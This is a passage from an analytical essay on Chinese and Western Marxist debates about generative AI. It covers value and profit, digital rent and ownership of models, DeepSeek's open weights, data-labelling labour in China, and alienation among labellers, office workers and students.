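The owners could get back to a 50 per cent return if equipment became cheaper. If c fell from 50 to 10, the profit of 10 would be half of the total cost. Working the translator harder would not be enough, because even if the translator worked for nothing, the firm would make 20 on costs of 50, which is 40 per cent. Selling more would leave the return at 17 per cent. If cheaper translation quadrupled demand, the firm could rehire the other three translators and its profit would return to 40, but its costs would rise to 240.

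Larry Liu (2025) concedes in a footnote to *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era*, which refers to the German Marxist Michael Heinrich, that a rise in the ratio of constant to variable capital (c/v) need not lower the profit rate if the ratio of surplus value to variable capital (s/v) rises enough. Marx called the falling rate of profit a tendency and listed forces that counteract it.

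Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, turns the reasoning into a model of a whole economy, in which artificial general intelligence gradually takes over work. Surplus value in the model is

s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L

where L is the total amount of work to be done, α the share of it that AI has actually taken over, φ the new value that a unit of living labour creates, and w its wage. The translation firm fits the formula, with L = 4, α = ¾, φ = 20 and w = 10, which gives a surplus of 10. As α approaches 1, surplus value approaches zero. The profit rate follows it down as long as firms still have to pay for some buildings and machines.

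Song distinguishes α from the share of work that AI could technically do. Firms adopt AI only when replacing a worker costs no more than the wage, and even then adoption takes time, so the surplus can last for years after AI becomes able to do the work. New kinds of work also matter because they raise L, the total amount of work. Once AI has taken over three-quarters of all tasks, L has to quadruple to keep living labour at its original level. The model helps show how these quantities interact, but Song assumes that AI creates no value, so the result is not evidence for that claim.

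### A firm with no workers

The zero in the table also depends on the assumption that each firm keeps the surplus value its own workers produce. Marx dropped this assumption in the third volume of *Capital*. Owners move their money to wherever returns are highest, which tends to even out profit rates between industries. Yu uses this to explain how a company with no workers could still make a profit.

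Suppose a translation firm without translators spends 60 on means of production and nothing on wages. A care home spends 20 on means of production and 40 on wages, and its carers produce a surplus of 40. Each owner has spent 60, so if both earn the same rate of profit, each gets 20. The translation firm's profit is real, but all of it comes from the surplus the carers produced. A profitable "dark factory" (a plant with no people in it) therefore does not contradict the theory.

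If only people create value, there would be no profit to share in an economy where nobody worked. Yu thinks capitalism would then collapse because AI can replace people as producers but not as consumers, leaving capital to sell only to itself. The lack of customers is a weaker reason than it looks, since owners could still eat, travel and commission buildings, and firms could still buy machines from one another.

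### Huang Zaisheng's production paradox

Huang Zaisheng, a professor at the Political College of China's National Defence University, calls the pattern in the translation firm a "production paradox", in which wealth expands while value shrinks (*Large Model Production and the Contemporary Interpretation of Marx's Labor Theory*, 2023). The firm turns out as many pages as before, but the new value in them, v + s, has fallen from 80 to 20. Huang compares capitalism in this condition to a black hole that swallows old value and can't produce new value.

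This comes with a "market paradox", in which firms produce more while cutting the wages that people would use to buy the output. In the example, the three dismissed translators together lose 30 a month. Someone else may spend that money, since translation has become cheaper for its buyers, but Huang expects such losses to spread through the knowledge professions and shrink the middle class whose spending has supported consumer markets. Huang also sees a "systemic paradox", in which production becomes more social while firms keep producing for private exchange.

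Huang thinks living labour is still part of production. Users give developers text and corrections for free, online crowdworkers label data, and couriers handle the final stage of delivery, which software can't do. Huang regards AI agents as "production proxies" that work under human supervision and belong to constant capital, like other equipment. But if capital kept replacing workers to the limit, Huang expects disorder in production and markets, followed by economic collapse.

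Prosperity can rise even as value falls. If a page costs 70 where it used to cost 120, anyone who needs one is better off. Value in Marx's sense matters to owners because their profits depend on it, and to workers because they need wages. In an economy that distributed goods in some other way, the paradox would be welcome, and Huang makes this point about a future socialism in which value withers away.

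### Why only humans?

Some Marxists outside China reject the premise on which all the other arguments depend, that only human labour creates value. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, in *Inhuman Power* (2019), argue that a sufficiently general AI might create value. According to Bozkurt's (2023) review of the book, they start from the abilities by which Marx distinguished human work, such as creativity, imagination and the capacity to learn and adapt. Research on animal behaviour suggests that these abilities are not unique to humans. Khreiche (2020), also reviewing the book, points to the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol as a challenge to the idea that only humans are creative. An AI that had all these abilities could cease to be fixed capital and become part of the proletariat. The blog essay *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* describes the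 same step as fixed capital turning into variable capital and generating surplus value by itself.

In 2019 this was speculation about systems that nobody had built. The agents of 2026, which can work for days on varied tasks, fit the description better, but ability alone would not be enough for them to create value. Marx treats an enslaved person as part of the owner's fixed capital, like draught animals, even though that person has every human ability. A wage worker, by contrast, owns their capacity to work and sells it for a limited time. An AI that a company owns and rents out is in the same position as the enslaved person or the machine, however capable it is.

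In the translation firm example, the pages are worth 70 once all firms have adopted AI, and the AI service is 10 of the 50 spent on means of production. If the AI instead received that 10 as a wage to spend as it liked, and counted as a worker with the same ratio of surplus to wages, the pages would be worth 80: 40 for means of production, 20 for wages and 20 for surplus. Their value would rise even though the same computation had produced the same text. Marx's theory already has similar results for human labour, absurd as this one looks. A cook's dinner has value in a restaurant but none at home, where it isn't made for sale.

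Huang gives a similar reply to scholars who call AI a "new labourer". Huang argues that labour and value are relations between people, so extending them to machines makes the concept of capital unrecognisable. Huang also finds it ironic that these scholars' view implies capitalism could continue forever without humans. The irony is fair, but this unwelcome consequence doesn't show that their view is false.

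Huang also gives a different reply, which undermines this one. Huang argues that today's agents are only tools because they are statistical predictors, while people still lead in intuition, innovation and emotional judgement. This is a claim about ability, so better machines could overturn it. Huang concedes that if AI ever became self-conscious, reflective and creative, the "new labourer" description would apply, with agents as the new wage workers of an "AI capitalism". But if value is strictly a relation between people, whether a machine is conscious shouldn't matter. The concession therefore implies that value was never strictly about people, and that the dispute with *Inhuman Power* is about when machines will count as labourers.

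Huang also discusses the American philosopher George Caffentzis, who argues that human labour creates value because people can refuse to work, which no machine can do. This argument does not depend on how clever machines are. Huang objects that it leaves out social relations, and that the power to refuse is useless to people nobody wants to hire. The second objection is about bargaining strength, and Caffentzis could accept it without giving up his account of where value comes from. A machine that refused to work would be a harder case for him. Chatbots already decline some requests, but this is more like a safety feature than a strike, because developers trained them to do it.

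Wang and Jiao (2025) also dissent from within China, arguing in *The Value Creation of Artificial Intelligence* that AI does create value. They claim that earlier machines objectified the products of human creative ability, whereas general AI objectifies creativity itself, and they present this as a development of the labour theory. But Marx never made creativity the test of whether work creates value. An hour of dull packing work creates value, while a brilliant idea that nobody puts into a product for sale does not. Proving that AI is creative would therefore not settle whether it creates value, and for the same reason, the claim that machines lack creativity does little to support Huang's argument.

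Su and Qi (2026), in *A Critique of Misinterpretations of Marx's Labor Theory of Value*, argue that machines seem to create value because the logic of capital mystifies the replacement of workers. This may explain why people believe that machines create value, but it does not show that the belief is false.

### The objection from outside Marxism

Most economists think the dispute rests on a mistake, because they explain prices by costs, scarcity and what buyers will pay, without a separate substance called value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies this objection to AI, arguing that once a system can reproduce a piece of cognitive work with little extra human labour, the labour in that work explains neither the work's market price nor its contribution to welfare.

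Marxists have a good answer to half of this objection. Marx kept use value separate from value because he never claimed that value measures welfare. The labour theory also predicts a lower price when AI reduces the labour needed to reproduce a translation, as in the fall from 120 to 70. The objection is stronger where something takes little labour to produce but its price stays high, as with a scarce chip or a model that only one company can offer. Marxists then have to explain part of the price by monopoly and rent, which leaves less of it for labour to explain.

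A more technical objection is that the algebra of surplus value doesn't single out labour, as the American economist John Roemer showed in 1982. One can measure every product by the steel or energy that goes into it, directly and indirectly, and in an economy that makes a profit, producing a unit of energy takes less than a unit of energy. In that sense energy is "exploited" too. This is awkward in the case of AI, because data centres run on electricity, and a theorist could use the same mathematics to build an "electricity theory of value" for an automated economy. The usual Marxist reply is that only people can be wronged, organise or go on strike. That is a moral and political reason to care about labour, but it doesn't show that labour alone accounts for profit.

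The two sides also disagree about the table's last row. On the strict Marxist view, profit in a fully automated economy would be zero. On the mainstream view, such an economy could still pay its owners a return as long as chips, land or energy were scarce. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in which output rises rapidly while wages and labour's share of income fall.

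### What has happened to jobs

The labour theory has led to different forecasts for employment. Larry Liu, of Morgan State University in Baltimore, compares Marx with the English economist David Ricardo and finds that Ricardo worried more about permanent unemployment. In this reading of Marx, the unemployed, his "reserve army of labour", hold wages down until hiring them is profitable again, usually in worse jobs. Cheap workers also make machines less attractive. Huang starts from the same theory and expects mass technological unemployment if AI outdoes people at all kinds of work. *Will the Emergence of ChatGPT Make Workers Unemployed* (Xiao and Zhang, 2024) also starts from it, but concludes that ChatGPT will give rise to new forms of human labour rather than replace it.

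Huang's forecasts for particular groups of workers are easier to check. In a companion article, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the New Domain of Value Movement*, Huang expects machines to take over routine labelling and writing in online crowdwork, while freelancers with unusual skills earn more. Huang cites research in which ChatGPT labelled tweets more accurately than human annotators, for less than $0.003 each, about a twentieth of the price on Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk. Couriers and drivers would keep their jobs longer, because robots still lacked their agility.

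The early evidence fits the first part of this. Larry Liu cites research showing that freelancers lost work and income after chatbots appeared. Liu also reports that online job advertisements on Indeed fell by 45 per cent for software and 32 per cent for finance between late 2022 and the end of 2023. But interest rates were rising then and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, so AI can't account for all of these declines. The American labour force grew by four million over a slightly longer period, to September 2024.

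Two studies from 2025 used better data and reached different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed steady. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

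The results are compatible if American employers mainly stopped hiring beginners, since the Danish study was about the average worker. Marx remarked that the new jobs machinery creates help those who come after the displaced workers more than the displaced workers themselves. The American pattern is nearly the reverse, because the newcomers lose out. They could still be part of his reserve army, but they would have joined it without ever holding the job that the machine took.

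### What has happened to profits

The theory suggests that the firms that adopt first earn high profits, and that the rate of profit falls once everyone has caught up. It also suggests that equipment suppliers can make large profits in the meantime, even with few employees, by drawing on surplus value that workers produce elsewhere. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large models, reported net profits of about $77 billion on revenue of about $148 billion for the nine months to October 2025.

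A Marxist can explain this by Nvidia's hold on the market, and a mainstream economist can explain it by the scarcity of Nvidia's chips. These explanations are nearly the same, and neither assumes that the chips create value, so the figures don't help us choose between the theories. Losses at an AI developer wouldn't confirm a falling rate of profit either, because young companies often spend money before they earn it.

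An adequate test would have to cover a whole economy, after AI had come into general use and competition had brought prices down. If most paid work had disappeared by then and the average rate of profit stayed high for years, the strict version of the labour theory would be very hard to sustain. Its supporters might say that such an economy was no longer capitalist and that its profits were actually rents. Yu already has a defence of this kind, that once machines do all the work that things can do for people, the historical mission of both capital and the labour theory of value is over.

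## Who owns the models: private capital and socialist use

Even if a large model creates no value, its owner can charge people for using it. Wen Xu explains how owners gain this power in the 2025 article in *Marxism Research* that describes large models as objectified labour. His argument starts with a user typing a prompt and ends with a class conflict that he believes China's path of development can resolve.

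### From prompts to rent

A user who asks a chatbot for advertising copy also gives it wording, corrections and hints about what customers want. Wen calls this material "training data". The model breaks it up and recombines it into "generated data", such as copy, code or video. This output becomes a "data commodity" once it meets somebody else's need. People who use the text don't see the labour behind it, so they credit the model with abilities that came from human beings. The text can later become training data too.

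Wen then argues that AI companies at first work within existing property claims to data because they need to attract users, as ChatGPT did when it gained 100 million in two months. Once people depend on the service, the companies try to end users' claims and get the state to protect what they have invested in their databases. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo, in their article on labour emancipation, adopt the phrase "digital enclosure" for this process. The phrase recalls the fencing-off of English common land, which in Marx's account left peasants with nothing to sell but their ability to work.

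For Marx, rent is income from controlling access to something that competitors can't reproduce, such as fertile land. Wen argues that the owner of a large model collects a "digital rent" in the same way. Suppose a law firm pays 100 yuan for a month's access. Ignoring development costs, the owner spends 40 yuan on computing, and the usual profit on that spending is 10 yuan. The remaining 50 yuan is rent, which the owner can collect only as long as the law firm can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

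As more people rely on large models, the models begin to serve as public infrastructure, but a few companies still own them. Wen considers this the central contradiction of "AI capitalism", a term he takes from *Inhuman Power*. The contradiction sets digital capitalists against digital workers, and he expects the workers to become the system's gravediggers, the role the *Communist Manifesto* gives the proletariat.

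The account of rent is more convincing than the account of data. Wen defines training data as what users supply while they use a model. He also reports that the amount has grown a hundredfold since 2020, to around ten trillion tokens, but most of that text came from the web. This strengthens the charge of appropriation, since many of the people who wrote it never agreed to terms of service. It also means that digital workers have less power than Wen suggests, because if users went on strike, the model's owner would lose customers but keep most of the data. As developers train more on problems whose answers a computer can check, the owner's power depends less on data and more on chips.

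Wen describes models as they were in late 2024. He reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 83 per cent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4o. He also cites Apple research in which models did worse as problems gained extra clauses, and concludes that their mathematical reasoning is fragile. By late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the fragility he describes no longer limits what they can do. The argument about ownership still holds, because a more capable model can command a higher rent.

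### Putting people before capital

Wen's solution is "Chinese-style modernisation", the Party's name for its own path of development. He writes that it has changed the contradiction by putting people before capital. In his account, owners under AI capitalism keep the wealth that data produces, and the workers whom models replace fall into unemployment and poverty. The people share that wealth under socialism with Chinese characteristics, and the replaced workers become a driving force of modernisation. Wen still regards capital as a useful factor of production, but he thinks China should gradually remove its harmful effects. He also wants safeguards to stop large models from "enslaving" people.

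All this takes up less than a page of an eleven-page article. Wen spends the other ten arguing that the conflict comes from private ownership, yet he proposes a different priority rather than a different owner. He writes that the same model has different social effects under different kinds of capital, but the models he names (ChatGPT, Sora and o1) are all American, and he doesn't say what kind of capital Alibaba or DeepSeek is.

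His claim about replaced workers is easier to check. Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, describe a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. Chan and Fu call this an increasingly common scenario. The case doesn't show that such workers will stay unemployed, but Wen associates this kind of event with capitalism, and he describes no mechanism that would have led to a different outcome in Beijing.

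### Capitalist and socialist application

These writers distinguish a machine from its capitalist application, which lets them condemn what American companies do with AI while recommending the technology itself. Xu Jingyi, a professor at the School of Marxism of Jilin University, details the capitalist application in *马克思机器体系理论视域下人工智能技术资本主义应用困境研究* (2025; roughly, "The predicament of the capitalist application of AI in light of Marx's theory of machinery"). Xu argues that capital uses AI to hire gig workers worldwide at the lowest available wage, puts other workers out of work, and pours money into chips, software and shares while manufacturing stagnates.

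The half of Xu's paper on socialism relies partly on China's strength in manufacturing. Chinese factories installed 276,300 industrial robots in 2023, more than seven times as many as American factories did. But Xu earlier blames robots and automation for the loss of 1.3 million production jobs in American manufacturing between 2007 and 2020, so the paper treats the same machines as a harm in the United States and an achievement in China. The difference would have to lie in what happens to the workers. Xu proposes that local governments help them move to regions at other stages of development, which is sensible, but a capitalist government could adopt the same policy.

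Lan Yang's *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* explicitly defines socialist application as using the "holistic", "people-centered" and "long-term" nature of the socialist system to overcome the blindness, profit-seeking and risks of technical development. Because this defines socialist application by its good results, no evidence could count against the system. If a Chinese company used AI to cheat its workers, Lan could say that the application wasn't properly socialist.

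Lan also quotes Marx's remark that machinery would have a quite different scope in a communist society, which suggests a better test. Marx's reason, given in *Capital*, is that an employer compares the price of a machine with the wages it saves, while a society that wanted to reduce toil would compare the labour needed to make the machine with the labour it replaces. Suppose a program that labels images takes 15 hours of labour to build for every 20 hours of labelling it replaces, and the labellers' wages for those 20 hours are worth only 10 hours of labour. The employer keeps the labellers because they are cheaper than the program, even though using the program would save society five hours of labour. On this test, socialist application would mean automating more of the dull and badly paid work, provided the people who did it kept an income.

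Several other things could differ in practice, and each could change while the rest stayed the same:

- A public body could own the weights, the chips and the data.
- The public could receive a share of the profits whoever the owner was.
- Labellers and engineers could have a say in their pay, pace and tasks. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo go furthest here, since they want workers to decide jointly how to develop algorithms.
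- Developers could train the model towards a different goal, for example rewarding it for solving a user's problem quickly and not for keeping the user online.

Training goals are a problem for the view that the technology is neutral, because somebody chooses what to reward during training, and that choice still shapes the model after its owner changes, like the preference that Noble found in machine tools. Liu and Li compare deep learning to a steam engine, whose thermal efficiency is the same in any kind of factory. The comparison holds for the mathematics but not for the training goals. Wen comes close to this point when he observes that employees under capital's control write the algorithms and select the data. However, Wen, Xu and Lan do not say what a socialist developer should reward instead.

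### DeepSeek's open weights

In December 2024, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), training took 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost $5.58 million, not counting earlier research, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and its effect on American share prices made news around the world.

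Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University's Center for Contemporary Marxism Abroad, discussed the release at a seminar the next month. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) ("Technical breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the age of AI"), Wang argues that DeepSeek broke America's monopoly by improving algorithms, which reduced the need for chips, and by releasing the result openly, which gave everyone access to it. Wang compares American dominance to the peace that Rome imposed on its empire, and what followed to China's Warring States period.

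"Monopoly" can refer to a country's lead over other countries or to a class's control over the means of production. Wang's evidence concerns the first, as does the evidence in Xiong Jie and Sérgio Amadeu's *DeepSeek为什么要开源?* ("Why did DeepSeek go open source?"), which treats leadership in AI as the power to set global standards and steer the technology towards social ends. When DeepSeek undercut OpenAI, one company threatened another's profits, which Marx would have called competition between capitals. That competition can benefit users a great deal and can wipe out the 50 yuan of rent in the law firm example, but it doesn't put the workers in charge of either company.

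Wang also draws a line between capitalism and socialism that has little to do with ownership. Wang contrasts effective accelerationism, which wants as few limits on technology as possible, with effective altruism, whose supporters put safety first and have called for a pause in training more powerful models. Wang thinks their rivalry is in a sense one between capitalism and socialism. By this measure, DeepSeek's release looks less socialist than its openness suggests, because Wang believes the release helped turn AI into a global contest in which governments pushed safety aside.

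In *以开源通用模型奠定数字社会主义的技术基石* ("Laying the technical cornerstone of digital socialism with open-source general models"), Xi Heng and Wang Han (2025), social-policy scholars at Northwest University in Xi'an, argue that open models turn the production of technology from a private activity into a social one and bring Marx's "association of free individuals" closer. They think data undermines private property because many people can use it at once. Liu Haijun made a similar argument about science. Xi and Wang also propose trials of a digital basic income, funded by market revenue from data.

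Their best example is a public computing facility that offers more than five exaflops, or five billion billion operations a second, to 170,000 developers. They see this as the beginning of distribution according to need. But an equal share would be about 30 trillion operations a second per developer, roughly what one gaming graphics card can do. That is enough to run a small model but far too little to train a rival to V3. The developers could pool the whole facility for one large project, but then someone would have to choose whose project to run.

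Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo are more careful. They suggest that open-source communities could become something like the workers' cooperative factories that Marx praised in the third volume of *Capital*, where the workers together are their own capitalist. DeepSeek interests them partly because it also published software for running models efficiently. But they think open source alone can't break capital's control, because big companies can use their advantages in data, computing and market access to absorb whatever the communities produce.

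Ownership in Marx's sense goes beyond legal title to the power to decide who uses the means of production, for what purpose, and who gets the product. Open weights transfer some of this power to users. A hospital that downloads DeepSeek's R1 can run it on its own machines, adapt it and keep its patients' data in-house, and DeepSeek can't take the copy back. But the hospital still needs chips and electricity, and it can't reproduce the model from scratch. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), a report on the website of China's commerce ministry, gives the Open Source Initiative's standard for open AI, which requires complete code, published weights and transparent training data. Truthdig's *Toward a People's AI* points out that DeepSeek isn't fully open source.

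The company also keeps the power to decide about the next model. Wang recalls that OpenAI began with a commitment to openness and then closed its models. If the developer of an open model does the same, its users have no vote. They do have real use of the open model, but models that one company can close are not yet common property.

Free weights can also shift rent from the owners of models to the owners of chips. If good models cost nothing and chips remain scarce, people who want to run a model will pay the owners of the chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* finds that Chinese start-ups rent computing from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and that some, including MiniMax, have begun building their own data centres. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia.

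### Labelling data in China

The companies behind China's leading models seek profits too. DeepSeek came out of the quantitative fund industry, which uses computers to trade securities. Alibaba and ByteDance fit Wen's description of digital capitalists as well as any American company, because they own both models and the infrastructure that others rent.

When Chinese Marxists write about AI, the companies they criticise tend to be foreign. Liu and Li use Facebook as their example of a company that monopolises data. Xu names no Chinese company, and illustrates badly paid data work with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where only the top 4 per cent of workers earn more than $7.25 an hour, and an OpenAI contractor in Kenya that paid under $2 an hour.

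Chinese social scientists outside the schools of Marxism have also studied data labelling within China. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) reports that American companies often send labelling to contractors and platforms abroad, while Chinese companies keep it in-house or send it to bases in smaller provincial cities, a practice called "inland-sourcing". Local governments and private firms often manage these bases jointly. The University of Washington's *The Invisible Labor of AI* (2026) describes the result as a gap within one country, with the value in the coastal cities and the repetitive work in inland provinces and county industrial parks.

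Labellers' pay varies widely. Sixth Tone, a news site in Shanghai, reports that they earn 4,000 to 5,000 yuan a month in Qingjian, a county in the north-west, and around 10,000 in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Even so, labelling is among the best-paid work available to many women in Qingjian. The worst cases involve vocational students who did labelling as interns in 2018 and 2019. Rest of World (2023) cites interviews with them by Xia Bingqing, a researcher at East China Normal University. Some received nothing, and others earned 0.2 yuan for each box they drew around an object in a picture, so they would have had to draw 20,000 boxes a month to earn 4,000 yuan.

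Rest of World also spoke to a recent graduate who had worked 60-hour weeks labelling street footage for a car maker. The job paid around $500 a month, or a little under $2 an hour, which is about the rate that Xu condemns in Kenya. This is one person's account, and the cost of living differs between the two countries. Still, if low pay for labelling in Nairobi shows capitalist application, then similar pay in southern China either shows the same thing or needs a different explanation.

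Xia and the sociologist Wu Tongyu describe the case that most damages the idea of socialist application in *科技資本與地方發展的糾葛* (2025) ("The entanglement of technology capital and local development"). In 2019 and 2020 they observed a labelling base that a technology company ran with the local government in a poverty-relief community. As the company's need for data changed, the base became more commercial and lost its ties to the community. Its management also moved from winning workers' consent towards relying on compulsion, a distinction Wu and Xia borrow from the sociology of work. They judge the new regime to be far harsher than that of industrial capitalism. That is a strong claim given what Marx reported about Victorian mills, but their evidence that control became tighter doesn't depend on it.

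Other studies also find that workers are closely controlled but not helpless. In *可见、遮蔽与调适* (2024) ("Visibility, concealment and adaptation"), Zheng Suxia and Zhang Ying describe labellers on an online assembly line supervised by algorithms, who respond by learning new skills or leaving the platforms. In *數字勞動框架下的平台勞工能動性* (2025) ("The agency of platform workers"), Xia and Wu study disabled labellers and show how organisations of disabled people soften the system by adding what the researchers call "human logic" to it.

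### The state's power over capital

Defenders of the Chinese system reply that private companies may own the models, but the state directs them and limits what they can do. Lan calls this the "harnessing of capital", in which the government uses capital's drive to innovate and prevents its "disorderly expansion". In *人工智能赋能新质生产力* ("How AI empowers new quality productive forces"), Zhou Wen and Yang Zhengyuan of Fudan (2025) describe a "whole-nation system" that combines state and market in a single innovation network, whose tasks include open-source development.

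Independent research supports part of this. Wu, Muldoon and Xia find that the American government protects chips and data centres but leaves labelling to the market, whereas the Chinese government invests heavily in data and regulates technology companies strictly. Liu and Li point to the "East Data, West Computing" project, which sends data from the crowded east to computing centres in the west over the network of state-owned China Mobile. They say that the project has broken capital's monopoly over core technology. It has at least put one necessary part of the system under public ownership, but it doesn't give the public control of the models that run on it.

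The state uses its power partly to expand the data-labelling industry. In December 2024 the National Data Administration issued guidelines for developing the industry. *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), a report by the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and a China Telecom subsidiary, treats the industry as the core productive force behind good datasets. The labour ministry also promotes AI training as a source of jobs for young people, according to *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment* (Guo, 2025). These policies may bring work to places that need it, but a government that wants a large and competitive labelling industry also has a reason to keep labelling cheap.

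Wu and Xia's labelling base is a good test because the state was involved from the start, with the aim of helping poor people. They conclude that the local government's changing role decisively shaped the base. Nationally, by their account, the authorities sided with capital in the 1990s for the sake of growth, and since about 2015 have tried to balance economic gains against social stability and poverty relief. So the state can protect workers, and sometimes does, but how much depends on what officials want at the time.

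Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, mocked people who called every state takeover socialist. If a state tobacco industry was socialism, he said, then Napoleon and Metternich belonged among its founders. A Chinese Marxist can answer that what matters is which class the state serves, and that the Party governs for the people. This moves the argument from who owns the models to whom the Party represents, which is much harder to test with evidence about AI. Liu and Li's standard, that workers should jointly decide how algorithms are developed and share the data, is easier to apply, and the labelling base that Wu and Xia studied was moving away from it.

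## What alienation means when a chatbot does the work

The people at that labelling base had little say over their work. Marx would have called them alienated, and Chinese Marxists now also apply the term to office staff who work with a chatbot and to anyone who lets one do their thinking. Marx distinguished four forms of alienation, which don't fit all these people equally well.

### Marx's four forms

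The 1844 *Manuscripts* start with the worker's product. The employer owns it and adds it to their capital, so the more workers produce, the more power capital has over them. Marx then argues that the product could become foreign to its maker only if the work was already foreign. Someone else directs the work, and the worker does it only for the wage. His evidence is that people shun such work "like the plague" when nothing compels them to do it.

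Alienation from human nature follows from this. Marx thinks that people, unlike animals, can make their own activity an object of will and choice. A bee builds what it or its young need, while people also make things when no need drives them. Wage labour reduces this ability to a means of staying alive. Workers also become alienated from other people. If neither the work nor its product belongs to the worker, they must belong to someone else. Marx rules out the gods and nature, so the alien power over the worker must be another human being.

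Wood (1998), in *Alienation*, stays close to this account and treats wage labourers' alienation from their product as Marx's basic concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines the term much more widely, as a problematic separation between a self and something that properly belongs with it. On that definition, two sisters who have fallen out are alienated from each other, even if their separation has nothing to do with work.

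The table applies the four forms to three people.

| Alienation from | Data labeller | Office worker told to use a model | Student who lets a model write an essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | A client owns the labels and trains a model on them | The employer owns the report, as it did before | The student has the essay but didn't make it |
| The activity | A rulebook and a quota fix each step | The manager decides that the model drafts and the worker checks | The student chose to skip it |
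| Human nature | The labeller sells judgement in pieces lasting seconds | The worker gets less practice in reasoning | Writing is only a means to a grade |
| Other people | Labellers compete with strangers for tasks | Colleagues compete to produce more with the model | The teacher comments on work the student didn't do |

### The labeller

The data labeller's work closely fits Marx's account of alienation. Suppose she compares pairs of chatbot answers for a contractor and marks the better one. Her choices help train a model that belongs to the contractor's client. Marx's weavers also made cloth for someone else's profit, but if her choices are good, the model, unlike cloth, may learn to do her job.

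A data labeller may not feel alienated, and some of the labellers in Qingjian, who are well paid by local standards, may like their work. Marx describes the alienated worker as unhappy, but his argument depends on who owns and directs the work, not on how the worker feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes subjective alienation, which a person feels, from objective alienation, which can exist without the feeling. A survey that found labellers content would therefore be evidence against subjective alienation but not against objective alienation. To show that a labeller is objectively alienated, a Marxist has to point to the contract, the quota and the ownership of the data.

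### The office worker

Suppose an insurance clerk who used to write claim assessments now corrects a model's drafts. The insurer already owned the assessments, so the model changes little about the product. One difference is that the clerk's corrections may become training data, like the prompts in Wen Xu's account.

The bigger change is in the activity of labour. Zhu Hongwei, in *"Human-AI Collaboration" and the Transformation of Labor Forms*, calls the model a "partner" in labour, but adds that capital's command over labour has not fundamentally shifted. Zhu also expects "deskilling", because instant answers keep people from developing complex abilities. A new clerk learns to judge claims by writing a lot of mediocre assessments. If the model writes every first draft, the clerk may never learn to notice when a draft is wrong.

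In *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* (roughly, "The capitalisation of digital technology and the new alienation of labour"), published six months before ChatGPT's release, Xiao Feng (2022) describes "active but forced labour". White-collar staff take on longer hours and harder tasks without being ordered to, because they fear that a machine will replace them if they don't. This sensibly extends Marx's idea of forced labour, because Marx's worker was also legally free to leave but had to work for a wage.

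How far the idea of alienation applies depends on the job. Zhang Yongxue (2024), in *从自动化技术到生成式人工智能* ("From automation to generative AI"), found that technology tightens control over low-skilled workers, but not significantly over high-skilled ones. A senior lawyer who decides when to consult a chatbot and a call-centre agent who has to read out its suggestions both "work with AI", but only the agent has lost much control over the work.

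### The student

The student's case is the hardest to fit into Marx's account. Marx describes a worker who doesn't own what he makes, but the student owns her essay and didn't make it. Nobody ordered her to use the chatbot and nobody sells her essay, although the model's owner may collect a subscription. Marx's remark that workers shun labour like the plague when nothing compels them to do it also applies to her. But if she avoids writing whenever she can, the essay was probably alien to her before she had a chatbot, because it was only a way to get a grade and a job.

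Alienation from human nature fits better. In *智能机器的异化危机与批判向度* ("The alienation crisis of intelligent machines and the direction of critique"), Huang Shanshan and Guo Chunxi (2024) describe the alienation of intellectual workers as the loss of their standing as free thinkers. Something similar can happen to a student. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

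The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's account of alienation would cover the student's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaeggi drops the claim about human nature and asks whether people can experience their actions as their own. By that test the student is alienated, because she can't say much about "her" essay. But her problem is now one of authorship, and Marx's explanation of alienation no longer applies to her because it depends on an employer.

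### Does ChatGPT make work less alienating?

In *ChatGPT热潮下异化劳动理论再思考* ("Rethinking the theory of alienated labour amid the ChatGPT craze"), Kong Jiangyan (2024), of the School of Marxism at Southeast University in Nanjing, argues that ChatGPT greatly eases alienated labour because it shortens the labour time a task requires. However, Kong doesn't think ChatGPT can abolish alienated labour, because it can't yet upgrade itself and the existing version has little effect on the mode of production.

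The claim about time is incomplete, because saving time reduces alienation only if the worker gets the time saved. If a report that used to take six hours now takes two, the clerk might go home early, or the employer might ask for three reports a day. Xiao quotes Marx's observation that capital tends to create disposable time and then turn it into surplus labour.

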